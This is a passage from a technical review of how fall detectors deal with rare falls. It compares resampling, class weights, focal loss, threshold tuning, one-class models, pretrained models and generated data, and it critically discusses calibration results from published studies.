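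| Share of ordinary windows kept | Ordinary windows per fall | Original threshold that equals 0.5 | False alarms that one missed fall is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 145 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 50% | 73 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 10% | 14.5 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 0.7% | 1 | 0.007 | 145 |

A researcher who balances these classes and uses a decision threshold of 0.5 in effect treats a missed fall as being as bad as 145 false alarms. The number 145 depends on how many hours of ordinary activity were recorded and is unrelated to the harm a missed fall does. Including each fall ten times shifts the odds by the same factor as keeping a tenth of the ordinary windows.

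The equivalence is exact only for a classifier that estimates the probabilities perfectly in both cases. In practice, a classifier that trains on fewer windows gives noisier scores. Multiplying the odds by $s$ undoes the shift. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues tested a correction of this kind for balanced training data in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, using simulations and records from a large stroke trial. The corrected models were generally much better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and had the same AUROC.

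### Why SMOTE has no exact correction

Random undersampling removes non-fall windows at the same rate throughout the feature space, so it multiplies the odds of a fall by the same factor everywhere. SMOTE adds synthetic falls on the lines between recorded falls, and because some regions receive far more of them than others, the change in odds varies by region.

Suppose two regions of the feature space each contain 2 falls and 100 ordinary windows, so the true probability of a fall in each is about 2%. SMOTE adds 400 synthetic falls to the first region, because that region lies between many recorded falls, and 100 to the second. A classifier trained on the result would give windows in the two regions scores of about 0.80 and 0.50, and no single correction factor could bring both back to 2%.

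Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested whether the standard correction works for models trained with SMOTE. Liu measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into ten bins by score and averages the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. For boosted trees trained with SMOTE, the ECE was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Isotonic regression, which learns a rising step function from scores to frequencies on held-out data, reduced it to 0.026.

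Liu hypothesizes that the uneven placement of synthetic points explains these results. The results fit that hypothesis but don't isolate the effect of placement, because the boosted trees had an ECE of 0.082 even without resampling, and a correction for the class mix can't fix errors that have another cause.

### Changing the loss instead of the data

Class weights leave the data alone and multiply the loss for each fall by a number $w$:

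$$\text{loss} = -\,w\sum_{\text{falls}}\ln p_i \;-\sum_{\text{ordinary}}\ln(1-p_i)$$

For windows with a true fall probability $p$, the score $q$ that minimises this loss satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Weighting each fall by $w$ shifts the model's predictions in the same way as copying each fall $w$ times. With a weight of 10, a threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to a threshold of 0.09 in the unweighted model. The "balanced" option in common software sets the weights in inverse proportion to class size, which here gives a fall 145 times the weight of an ordinary window.

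Focal loss, which researchers first developed for finding objects in images, reduces the influence of windows that the classifier already gets right. For a fall with predicted probability $p$, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

and for an ordinary window it is $-p^{\gamma}\ln(1-p)$. The exponent $\gamma$ is often 2, and setting it to 0 gives the usual log loss. Suppose a classifier gives each of the 20,783 ordinary windows a score of 0.02 and each of the 143 falls a score of 0.10. Under log loss, the ordinary windows contribute 420 to the total and the falls 329, so most of the loss comes from windows that the classifier already handles well. Under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, the ordinary windows contribute about 0.2 and the falls 267.

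Focal loss also distorts probabilities, but differently from class weights. It pulls scores towards 0.5, so with $\gamma = 2$ a window with a true fall probability of 10% ideally gets a score of about 0.31. Because the formula treats the two classes symmetrically, a true probability of 0.5 still gets a score of 0.5. With a perfectly flexible model and an alarm threshold of 0.5, focal loss alone would therefore raise alarms for the same windows as log loss. Developers often add a class weight to shift the cut-off.

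Logit adjustment builds the class mix into the formula for the probability. The logit is the logarithm of the odds. During training, the model's output $f(x)$ passes through

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = f(x) + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of falls in the training data. In Palmerini and colleagues' data the added constant is about −5. It accounts for rarity, so $f(x)$ only has to measure how much more often a signal occurs in falls than in ordinary movement. A developer can then replace the constant with one that fits the wearer, such as −10.6 for one fall in 40,000 windows. A simpler version adjusts the logits of an ordinary model after training, which is the same as moving the threshold.

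### Why weights can fade in large neural networks

Where falls and ordinary windows overlap, a classifier can't fit both, and a larger weight on falls makes it favour them. A large neural network may be able to fit both on its training data, so weighting may have little effect. With a hundred thousand parameters and only 143 falls to fit, it can learn to score every training fall near 1 and every ordinary training window near 0.

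Giving falls a weight of 145 can shift the logit by about 5, the natural logarithm of 145. That is a large shift when most logits lie between −3 and 3. But a network that already separates the classes in its training windows can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its outputs. Once the logits reach 20 for falls and −20 for ordinary windows, a shift of 5 moves none of them across zero. The loss is then close to zero for every window, so multiplying it by 145 changes little. For a new window that lies between the two groups, the weight still makes some difference, but the difference shrinks as training continues.

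The effects of duplicating falls and of the constant in logit adjustment can also fade as the network fits the training data very closely. Stopping training early or penalizing large parameters preserves more of these effects by preventing such a close fit. Moving the threshold after training avoids the problem, but the threshold has to be chosen on data from held-out people, since the scores on the training windows are all near 0 or 1.

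Something similar can happen with decision trees. If a tree keeps splitting until each final group contains only one class, class weights can affect which splits the tree makes, but a group containing only falls will still predict a fall whatever the weights. This may be one reason class weights barely changed calibration in Liu's experiments, where the average ECE over random forests and boosted trees rose from 0.052 to 0.058.

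### What resampling did to logistic regression

In 2022, van den Goorbergh and colleagues made the best-known case against resampling. They trained logistic regression models on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, then tested every model on data with the original mix of classes.

In an ovarian cancer example with three predictors and a test set of 674 women, every model had an AUROC of 0.79 or 0.80. Resampling had no advantage over changing the threshold, because the resampled models with a threshold of 0.5 had about the same recall and specificity as the original model with its threshold lowered to 0.192.

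Resampling made the predicted probabilities much worse. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this by the calibration intercept, the average amount that the predicted logits would have to move to match the observed outcomes. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means that the predictions are too high. The intercepts were about 0.05 for the original models and −1.32 to −1.50 for the resampled ones. The resampled values are close to the −1.44 given by the odds formula, since the training data had 4.2 women without cancer for each woman with it and the natural logarithm of 4.2 is 1.44.

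Their simulations covered 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and event rate, with 2,000 datasets for each. The intercepts again followed the formula.

| Share of people with the event | Shift that balancing should cause | Median intercept after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Resampling never raised the median AUROC. Undersampling often lowered it, most of all when events were rare, samples were small and there were many predictors. In one setting, undersampling left about 25 events and 25 non-events to fit 24 predictors, and ordinary logistic regression often broke down.

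Inflated probabilities do harm when someone acts on them. In the cancer example, a doctor who used a resampled model to refer every woman with a predicted risk above 30% would have done worse than one who referred nobody, after weighing the unnecessary referrals against the useful ones. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues could correct the average error by re-estimating the intercept on the original data, but the corrected models still ranked patients no better.

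Logistic regression is an easy case for this argument, because it estimates a probability for every input and the simulated data suited it. The experiments also tested no event rate below 1%, and falls are rarer than that in any realistic stream of sensor data.

### Other kinds of model

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in more flexible models in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They simulated 18 scenarios with events in 50%, 20% or 2% of patients. In each, they combined six algorithms with undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE, SENN or no resampling. Two of the algorithms, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, also undersample internally.

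When events made up 2% of the data, every kind of resampling improved AUROC for support vector machines and random forests but worsened it for XGBoost (a form of boosted trees), RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble. Plain logistic regression beat RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble in the scenarios with eight predictors, even though both were designed for imbalanced data.

The gain for support vector machines is relevant to fall detection because Palmerini and colleagues' most promising fall detector used one. The gain probably arises because a support vector machine learns which class is more probable, not how probable each class is. If events are rare, nearly every patient is more likely to be event-free, so training does little to make the model distinguish a risk of 1% from a risk of 10%. Balancing the data moves the decision boundary to where those differences affect the classification. Logistic regression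 already estimates risks across the whole range, so it has less to gain from balancing.

Resampling still made nearly every model overestimate risk. The main exception was random forests with oversampling, which kept their calibration in many of the simulations, perhaps because extra copies of the same cases change little in a finely split tree. But in real data on 34,098 intensive care patients, every resampled model overestimated the risk of death. Resampling also lowered AUROC in these data for every algorithm except the support vector machine, which improved slightly. The random forest without resampling had the highest AUROC.

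After recalibration, undersampling sometimes gave slightly better results than no resampling for support vector machines and random forests, as did oversampling for random forests. Carriero and colleagues recalibrated each model on its own test data, which makes recalibration look a little better than it would be in practice.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, moved from simulations to ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The tasks included predicting diabetes, low blood sugar and death in intensive care, and the rarer outcome made up between 1.9% and 34.9% of cases. They rebuilt existing prediction models, in some cases with the help of the researchers who had developed them, and changed only the class mix in the training data. The typical changes from the original models were small:

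| Method | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random oversampling | −0.002 |
| Random undersampling | −0.004 (could be chance) |
| SMOTE | −0.01 |

Calibration worsened more. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (higher is worse), rose by 0.029 to 0.080, which is a large change for a rare outcome. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of participants had, undersampling raised one model's score from 0.027 to 0.184. SMOTE lowered another model's AUROC on the same data from 0.84 to 0.73.

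Undersampling clearly raised AUROC in one case, from 0.88 to 0.91, for a random forest predicting low blood sugar from 3.7 million measurements, 1.85% of them low. This dataset is the most like a stream of sensor windows, and it was so large that undersampling still left many thousands of events and non-events. But AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The forest ranked cases better overall but worse among the highest scores, where a fall detector has to set its threshold to keep false alarms rare. A developer who compared only AUROC would have chosen the worse version for that purpose.

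Andersen and colleagues balanced the classes 1 to 1 in every test, and note that a milder ratio such as 1 to 4 might distort the probabilities less. They did not test class weights or focal loss.

### Studies in which resampling seemed to help

Liu's experiments are more favourable to SMOTE. Liu tested random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets, repeating five-fold cross-validation ten times. The common class was between 1.9 and about 3 times as large as the rare one in four datasets, and 70 times as large in the fifth.

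| Training method | AUROC | AUPRC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.850 | 0.606 | 0.052 |
| SMOTE | 0.867 | 0.612 | 0.061 |
| Random oversampling | 0.863 | 0.610 | 0.064 |
| Class weights | 0.861 | 0.609 | 0.058 |
| Random undersampling | 0.839 | 0.585 | 0.186 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.848 | 0.593 | 0.021 |

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities, again on held-out data. It made the SMOTE models better calibrated than the original ones, but they lost the AUROC gain from SMOTE and ended slightly below the original models. The curve keeps each model's scores in the same order, so it can't have caused the drop by itself. Part of the loss comes from holding back 30% of the training data to fit the curve. Merging predictions from separately calibrated models may also have disturbed the ranking. In a separate test, a plain model trained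 on 70% of the data had an AUROC of 0.830, against 0.802 for SMOTE with Platt scaling.

Undersampling harmed calibration most on the dataset with a ratio of 70 to 1. That dataset had only 34 rare cases, so balancing left about 50 training points, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes the rise to the tiny training set, because a model trained on another random set of about 50 points did equally badly. But that set was balanced too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having little data from the effect of changing the class mix. The changed mix alone could explain much of the rise, because a model that gave everyone a probability of 0.5 when only 1.4% are positive would have an ECE of about 0.49.

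Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023) report much bigger gains in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*. They predicted which of 7,570 urology patients would return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days; 10% did. Between the original data and the data resampled with ADASYN, a random forest's AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.96, its recall from 8% to 91%, and its precision from 67% to 88%.

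These gains are probably not real. Welvaars and colleagues describe calculating the scores by cross-validation within each resampled dataset, and the logistic regression results fit that description. Undersampling left the model's AUROC at 0.77 but raised its recall from 9% to 66% and its precision from 53% to 70%. If a model ranks patients about as well as before, catching far more readmissions normally lowers its precision. The increase makes sense if half the test patients had been readmitted instead of a tenth. At the real rate of 10%, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 21%.

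SMOTE and ADASYN cause a further problem in such a test because they build synthetic patients from pairs of real ones, so a patient in the test portion can have near-copies in the training portion. The results fit this explanation. Undersampling, which creates no synthetic patients, raised the random forest's AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.83, while all the large gains came from methods that create them. A fall detector tested this way would seem to recognise new falls, but it would be recognising blends of falls it had already seen.

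Welvaars and colleagues also found that resampling inflated the predicted risks, and the studies agree on this. They disagree about ranking partly because they used different models. Resampling can help a support vector machine or a forest with default settings without helping logistic regression. Liu used mostly default settings and small datasets, whereas Andersen and colleagues kept the procedures that earlier researchers had developed for each task.

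Which method looks best also depends on the score. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Fetal Health Classification* (Hawrami, Cengiz and Dünder, 2026) tested five resampling methods with seven classifiers on fetal heart recordings. A random forest trained on the original data had the best average recall across the classes, while the same forest with a variant of SMOTE had the best F-measure. Both scores depend on the cut-off between classes, so neither can show whether resampling helped more than a better cut-off would have.

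*Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models* (Abdelhay, Shatnawi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to pool 15 years of clinical studies, and the results may settle some of this. In the first screening, fewer than one study in ten reported calibration, so the literature contains many claims of improved recall but little information on how resampling affects predicted probabilities.

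### Resampling in fall detectors

*Review of Fall Detection Techniques* (2016) describes a depth-camera system by Stone and Skubic, whose data had 400 ordinary examples for each fall. They cut this to 40 per fall by undersampling before training an ensemble of decision trees. That keeps a tenth of the ordinary examples, so a threshold of 0.5 on the reduced data again corresponds to about 0.09 on the original data. Debard and colleagues used a support vector machine with class weights on real falls filmed by cameras. The review warns that too many artificial falls can lead to overfitting, and that removing too much ordinary activity can leave the classifier too little to learn from.

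In their 2026 comparison of detectors on real falls, Aderinola and colleagues dropped ordinary training windows that didn't peak above 1.4 g, then oversampled falls by copying them at random until the classes were equal. They used no class weights. They applied these steps to every method and did not report results without them, so the experiment can't show whether they helped. The balancing may have contributed to the false alarms from FallLM, their model that turns movement into short sentences, because FallLM uses logistic regression, and balancing reliably inflates that method's scores.

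Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared results with and without resampling in *An Ensembled Penalized Federated Learning Framework for Falling People Detection*. Their data came from five people who each performed five sequences of activities while wearing position tags on the ankles, chest and belt. The classifier was an LSTM, a neural network that processes readings in order. They used SMOTE to raise falls to about 25% of the data, because they expected a fully balanced set to cause overfitting.

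| Training data | Recall | Precision | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% | 81.1% | 84.1% |
| SMOTE to 25% falls | 90.2% | 78.1% | 83.7% |

Lowering the threshold would also be expected to raise recall and reduce precision. The accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 4% of the test windows contained falls. If the share in the training data was similar, raising it to 25% multiplied the odds of a fall by about seven, which has roughly the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.12. Rao and colleagues did not test the original model with a lower threshold. They chose the version without SMOTE for their final system to limit false alarms.

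The gain of 2.8 points is also hard to interpret because it is measured per window rather than per fall. Each window started one reading after the previous one, so a single fall filled many nearly identical windows. The test data contained only one sequence per person, and a small change in how the model handled one fall could account for the gain.

Niyas, Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *FALLNEST*, balance the classes with a more elaborate method, dataset condensation, which replaces the whole training set with a few synthetic windows, half of them falls. The method clusters the real windows of each class and uses the cluster averages as the initial synthetic windows. It then adjusts these until training on them changes a neural network's parameters in much the same way as training on the real data, and the two sets produce similar internal features in the network.

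They tested the result on three datasets of simulated falls, with different people in the training and test sets. The comparison uses the same small network each time.

| Dataset | Training windows, condensed | Accuracy, condensed | Accuracy, full data | AUPRC, condensed | AUPRC, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SisFall | 146 | 93.5% | 99.85% | 0.891 | 0.999 |
| MobiFall | 32 | 95.5% | 100% | 0.975 | 1.000 |
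| KFall | 36 | 95.8% | 99.4% | 0.973 | 1.000 |

The network did better in every case when trained on the full, imbalanced data, so these results are no evidence that balancing improves detection. Condensation compressed the data impressively, to about 1% as many windows, but it didn't save time when training only one model. On SisFall, condensing the data and training on the result took about 90 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for training on the full data.

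In the same study, Niyas and colleagues also tested balancing at a fixed training-set size. They trained the network on small random sets of real windows, with either the natural class mix or equal numbers of fall and ordinary windows. Balancing lowered the AUPRC from 0.88 to 0.765 on SisFall and from 0.90 to 0.86 on KFall, but raised it from 0.915 to 0.932 on MobiFall.

Falls were not rare in any of these datasets. In the SisFall training data, 29% of the windows were labeled as falls, partly because every window took the label of its whole recording, even if it came from before the fall. A representative run had 97% specificity on SisFall. With a new window every two seconds, that would mean about 54 false positives per hour of similar activity. Home life is quieter than a laboratory session, but a usable detector would still need far higher specificity.

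None of these studies compares resampling with threshold tuning on real-world falls. A study could do so by training the same classifier on the original and the resampled windows, choosing a threshold for each version on the same held-out group of people, and counting the falls each catches at the same number of false alarms per hour. Correcting the scores for the class mix beforehand would not change the result, because each version gets its own threshold.

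Having few falls to test on makes it hard to tell whether resampling helps. The costream study tested its thresholds on only 21 held-out falls. If resampling caught one more of them, recall would rise by nearly five percentage points, but the improvement could easily be due to chance. A test of that size could not detect AUROC changes as small as those that Andersen and colleagues measured.

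## Learning from a handful of real falls

In real fall data, falls are both rare compared with ordinary windows (class imbalance) and few in total (scarcity). Weiss calls these relative and absolute rarity in *Mining with Rarity*. Changing the threshold, the class weights or the class mix can compensate for imbalance, but it doesn't add real falls to the training data.

### Ten falls or ten thousand

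A dataset with 10 falls among 1,000 windows is as imbalanced as one with 10,000 falls among a million. Both contain 1% falls and need the same correction, but a classifier can learn much more from the larger one.

| | 10 falls in 1,000 windows | 10,000 falls in 1,000,000 windows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary windows per fall | 99 | 99 |
| Expected examples of a kind that makes up 5% of falls | 0.5 | 500 |
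| Chance of having no example of that kind | 60% | practically zero |

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a general version of this for logistic regression. When events are very rare, the precision of the model's weights depends on the number of events and hardly at all on the total number of observations:

$$\text{standard error} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{number of falls}}}$$

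The larger dataset has 1,000 times as many falls, so the weights learned from it are about 32 times as precise. Adding ten million ordinary windows to the smaller dataset would barely help.

Wang's formulas also support King and Zeng's advice to keep only a few ordinary windows per fall, at least for estimating the weights. For a feature only weakly related to falls, keeping $k$ ordinary windows per fall multiplies the variance of its weight by about $1 + 1/k$, compared with keeping an unlimited number. One window per fall roughly doubles the variance, while five increase it by only about 20%. Copying falls at random doesn't make the weights more precise, and can make them less precise because some falls get more copies, and so more influence, by chance.

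### Rare kinds of fall within the rare class

A hundred falls may include only two or three of some kinds. *Falls Detection and Prevention Systems in Home Care for Older Adults* distinguishes soft falls, in which the person holds on to furniture, from heavy falls with an impact and falls in which someone slips down after losing consciousness. *Elderly Fall Detection Systems*, a 2020 survey, adds the case of someone who feels faint and rests against a wall before lying down.

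The 26 filmed falls in *Fall incidents unraveled* show how much real falls can differ from a quick drop followed by stillness. The loss of balance was prolonged in all of them. Some falls had two parts because the person grabbed something or someone else slowed the descent. Rolling could soften the impact, and some people kept moving afterwards. A detector trained only on hard trips may recognise none of these patterns.

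Weiss calls such small groups within a class rare cases. A classifier tends to handle them with rules that cover only a few training examples, and Weiss cites a study of 30 real datasets in which the vast majority of errors came from the rules with the fewest examples. Many programs can't distinguish a rare pattern from a coincidence, so they delete such rules. If the two classes are the same size, a rule needs at least seven examples, all from one class, to be significant at the 99% level. A kind of fall that makes up 5% of 112 falls has only five or six examples, which is below that threshold. However, deleting every small rule raises the overall error rate.

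Wrong labels also do more damage to rare cases than to common ones. In Weiss's illustration, two mislabelled points are enough to make a classifier miss a rare case completely, while four have no effect on a common one. Unreported falls are labelling errors too, and if people mostly forget to report soft falls, these errors affect the kinds of fall with the fewest examples.

Jo and Japkowicz went further, claiming that class imbalance does harm mainly by creating small groups within the rare class. According to *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling (2025)*, how much these groups matter is still an open question. If Jo and Japkowicz are right, copying every fall the same number of times leaves the main problem in place, because soft falls remain just as rare among the falls.

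### How many real falls a classifier needs

In their 2026 comparison of six methods on real falls, Aderinola and colleagues divided the 54 people in their data into five groups. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on each group.

| Method | What it extracts from the signal | Recall | Precision | F-measure | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
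| Mantis | features from a network pretrained on other time series | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| QUANT | quantiles | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| WEASEL | "words" based on frequencies | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| MiniRocket | responses to many fixed filters | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| MrSQM | "words" based on signal levels | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.1 |
| FallLM | signal levels plus the strength of the impact | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 2.4 |

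The last column is estimated from the average recall and precision, given one fall in each 20-minute recording. The F-measures of the top four methods varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between groups, about as much as the methods differ from one another, so none is clearly best.

In a second experiment, Aderinola and colleagues kept all the ordinary windows but trained on between 1% and 100% of the 112 training falls, with five random selections at each size. With 1%, or two falls, most methods performed very poorly. WEASEL and MrSQM detected no falls, while QUANT and MiniRocket caught only isolated ones. Mantis almost never raised a false alarm, but its F-measure of 0.11 implies that it caught only about 6% of falls. A lower threshold might have caught more.

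The training procedure balanced the classes by copying falls, but most classifiers still failed to recognise other falls, so imbalance does not explain the collapse.

FallLM did best with two falls, reaching an F-measure of about 0.35. Its levels of impact strength are fixed in advance, so two hard falls can be enough for it to associate strong impacts with falling. MrSQM uses similar letters without the impact levels and detected nothing until it had 25% of the falls. Aderinola and colleagues therefore credit the impact levels for FallLM's advantage, although the two methods differ in other ways.

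A score of 0.35 is far from usable. A detector that caught 80% of falls with that score would raise about 3.5 false alarms for each fall it caught, even with one fall every 20 minutes. FallLM's precision also varied widely depending on which two falls were in the training set, and its F-measure levelled off near 0.64 even with more training falls.

All the methods came close to their best results with 25% to 50% of the falls, or about 28 to 56. Aderinola and colleagues conclude that good detection may not require large collections of real falls. That is encouraging for common kinds of fall, but the experiment could hardly show progress on rare ones. Each test group had about 31 falls, so a kind that makes up 5% of falls would appear once or twice, and a detector could miss that kind every time and still have a good average. The test falls also came from the same repository as the training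 falls, with sensors in the same place on the body. Even if 50 falls are enough to train a detector, showing that it misses fewer than 1% of falls takes about 300.

### Learning only from normal movement

One-class models can be trained without any fall data. They learn what ordinary movement looks like and raise an alarm for anything that differs enough from it. *Detecting Unseen Falls from Wearable Devices using Channel-wise Ensemble of Autoencoders* (Khan and Taati, 2016) does this with autoencoders, neural networks that compress a signal into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. One version compressed 768 sensor readings into 31 numbers. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary movement should reconstruct a fall badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm.

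It is hard to decide how large the error has to be to signal a fall when there are no falls to test against. Khan and Taati tried four rules for setting this threshold on a German dataset with 26,576 ordinary windows and 84 fall windows. They always tested on a person whose data they had left out of training. The table shows results for the version with a separate autoencoder for each sensor channel and a majority vote among them.

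| Alarm threshold | Recall | False positive rate | False positives per hour of similar movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error in training | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Limit based on the standard deviation | 43% | 1.0% | about 56 |
| Largest error after removing outliers | 90% | 16.9% | about 950 |
| The same, after retraining without the outliers | 84% | 12.2% | about 690 |

The hourly figures are based on windows that were 1.28 seconds long and overlapped by half. The first rule failed because a single noisy window in the training data can push the limit above the error of every fall. Removing outliers fixed this but caused far too many false positives. Merging neighbouring alarms would reduce the number of false alarms, and so would quieter days, but probably not to the phone trial's rate of one every few weeks. On a second dataset, the same method with outliers removed caught 70% of the fall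 windows with a false positive rate of 6.7%.

Khan and Taati chose their settings by the geometric mean of recall and specificity. The third rule scored 0.86, but that score doesn't show that the detector would raise an alarm about every four seconds.

Neither dataset shows how the method performs on unplanned falls by older people. Young, healthy volunteers simulated the falls in the second dataset, and the German recordings came from people of various ages in what Khan and Taati call semi-natural conditions.

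Aderinola and colleagues object that unusual movement is not necessarily a fall. Jumping and dropping heavily into a chair are unusual but harmless. Suppose a heavy landing in an armchair produces a signal that appears in 1 of 10,000 ordinary windows and 1 of 1,000 falls, while a slow slide produces one that appears in 1 of 1,000 ordinary windows and 1 of 10 falls. The slide's signal is 100 times as common in falls as in ordinary movement, and the armchair signal only 10 times, so a detector should rank the slide higher. A one-class model ranks the armchair landing higher because its signal is rarer in ordinary movement.

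Khan and Taati's threshold tuning adds to the problem. They had no falls to tune on, so they removed the most unusual ordinary windows and used these as stand-ins. The tuning therefore favours settings that raise alarms for rare ordinary movements.

One-class models also need plenty of ordinary data. *Review of Fall Detection Techniques* warns that too little of it can cause excessive false alarms. According to *Contextual One-Class Classification in Data Streams* (2019), the model may draw too tight a boundary around a rare kind of normal behaviour or ignore it entirely. Someone who kneels to garden once a month might then get a false alarm each time. Examples of these rare normal movements are also scarce, but they are easier to record than falls.

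One-class models may still be useful when the phone, the wearer or the phone's position on the body changes. *Falls as anomalies?* (2015) compared one-class and two-class versions of two classifiers on smartphone data, and found the one-class versions mostly robust to these changes. The falls were simulated. Aderinola and colleagues left a comparison of the two approaches on real falls to future work.

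### Models pretrained on other data

A developer can also start with a model already trained on a large amount of other data. One such model, Mantis, was trained on many kinds of time series by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same signal and different outputs for different signals. Aderinola and colleagues then trained it further on falls.

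In the FARSEEING comparison, which used real falls, Mantis had the highest recall when trained on all 112 training falls. When trained on only two, it did far worse than FallLM. Pretraining on general time series seems to have given Mantis useful features but no information about what a fall looks like.

A multimodal language model, which processes both video and text, may already have learned that notion, because descriptions and footage of falls are common. *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on videos of real accidents without training them to detect falls. They detected falls about as well as smaller models trained for the task, but they often confused people who had fallen with people who were lying down. A detector must tell the two apart to find someone already on the floor.

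*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) applies the idea to low-resolution thermal video, which may be more acceptable at home than an ordinary camera. A low-cost detector runs all the time, and when it detects something, it sends a short clip to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, with a question about it. This keeps costs down, but the language model can't correct the detector's misses.

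### Generated falls

SMOTE blends recorded falls, whereas newer methods use neural networks to generate whole signals. Lakhdari, Li and colleagues (2025) used a generative adversarial network in *Privacy-aware IoT Fall Detection Services For Aging in Place*. One network produces artificial falls and another learns to tell them from recorded ones. Training the two against each other makes the artificial falls more realistic.

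Their data, from a radar sensor in a mock bedroom, contained 250 falls and 8,880 samples of ordinary activity. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The best of their four classifiers scored 57% on the original data, 84% with SMOTE, 88% with class weights and 91% with generated falls.

The lead over class weights is only 2.5 percentage points of balanced accuracy, which amounts to two or three falls, because the test set had about 50 falls and each counts for one point. Lakhdari and colleagues split the data at random, and each of the ten participants performed every kind of fall at least three times, so the generator could learn from near-copies of the test falls. The abstract gives a precision of 89.33%, but in the results that number is a combination of sensitivity and specificity. The participants were actors with an average age of 24 who imitated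 older people, so these results do not extend to real falls.

Diffusion models learn to generate realistic signals by removing noise step by step. *TransConv-DDPM* (2026) added falls generated this way to a training set, making it 60% ordinary activity, 20% recorded falls and 20% generated falls, and reported better scores. If the original set had the same recorded data, falls rose from 25% to 40% of the examples, and that shift alone could explain some of the gain. To show that the generated falls themselves help, a study would need to compare them with copies of recorded falls at the same ratio and test on real-world falls.

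A network trained only on recorded falls can't be expected to generate kinds of falls that are missing from the recordings. Text descriptions can add outside knowledge. *Scaling Human Activity Recognition* (2025) describes a method for general activities in which a language model writes descriptions of a movement, a second model turns each description into a 3D motion lasting five to ten seconds, and software calculates what a sensor at any of 22 points on the body would record. A developer could use this method to simulate a slow slide from a bed, or a person grabbing a table while falling.

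The quality of the simulated data then depends on what the motion model has learned. *Coverage-Aware Virtual IMU Augmentation for Low-Resource Human Activity Recognition* (2026) acknowledges that such models may be less reliable at generating movements that are poorly represented in the training data. *Understanding the Representation of Older Adults in Motion Capture Locomotion Datasets* (Yu and Wang, 2025) surveyed 41 public datasets and found older adults in only eight. Four others had younger actors moving in an "old" style. The simulation also assumes an ideal sensor, so it leaves out the effects of a loose belt, a tilted device and electrical noise.

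A biomechanical model can replace the language model. *Synthetic IMU Datasets and Protocols Can Simplify Fall Detection Experiments* (2023) reconstructed movements from video, calculated sensor signals for different body parts and trained a classifier on them. The classifier was 92% and 87% accurate on two datasets of recorded signals, comparable to one trained on recorded data. This result supports the simulated physics but is not evidence about unplanned falls.

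The best evidence that generated data helps detect real accidents comes from video. OmniFall includes 12,000 synthetic clips, about 17 hours, with controlled variety in people and surroundings. Schneider and colleagues trained models on synthetic scenes of people lying after a fall, which staged datasets often lack. On the genuine accident videos, these models distinguished "fallen" from "lying" much better than multimodal models without this training. It is unknown whether generated accelerometer signals would bring a similar gain.

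### Adapting to one person

A detector can also learn from its wearer's data, but one person provides plenty of ordinary movement and almost no falls. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Personalized Fall Detection by Balancing Data with Selective Feedback Using Contrastive Learning*. Ten people wore a smartwatch detector at home for three hours a day over six days. After every alarm, the watch prompted them to report whether they had fallen, and their answers became new training data.

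Yasmin and colleagues first added all of this feedback to the original data and retrained after every three hours of wear. Averaged over the ten people, recall dropped from about 0.80 to 0.41, while precision rose slightly. The model had received more and more examples that resembled falls but were labeled "no fall".

Yasmin and colleagues addressed this by keeping only about a fifth of the feedback. A neural network grouped similar windows together, and from each group the method kept the windows whose signal changed most from one reading to the next. Recall then rose to 0.88. In a separate comparison, choosing that fifth at random within the groups gave an F-measure of 0.85, against 0.91 for the full method. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding less feedback. A lower threshold might also have restored some of the lost recall, but they did not compare their method with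 one.

The recall figures are weak evidence of how well the retrained models detect the wearers' own falls. Yasmin and colleagues tested the models on each wearer's feedback combined with the original data, in which volunteers had simulated the falls.

The watch prompts the wearer for feedback only after an alarm, so missed falls never enter the training data, and no selection method can recover them. Even a wearer who falls three times a year, with a detector that catches four falls in five, would confirm only two or three a year.

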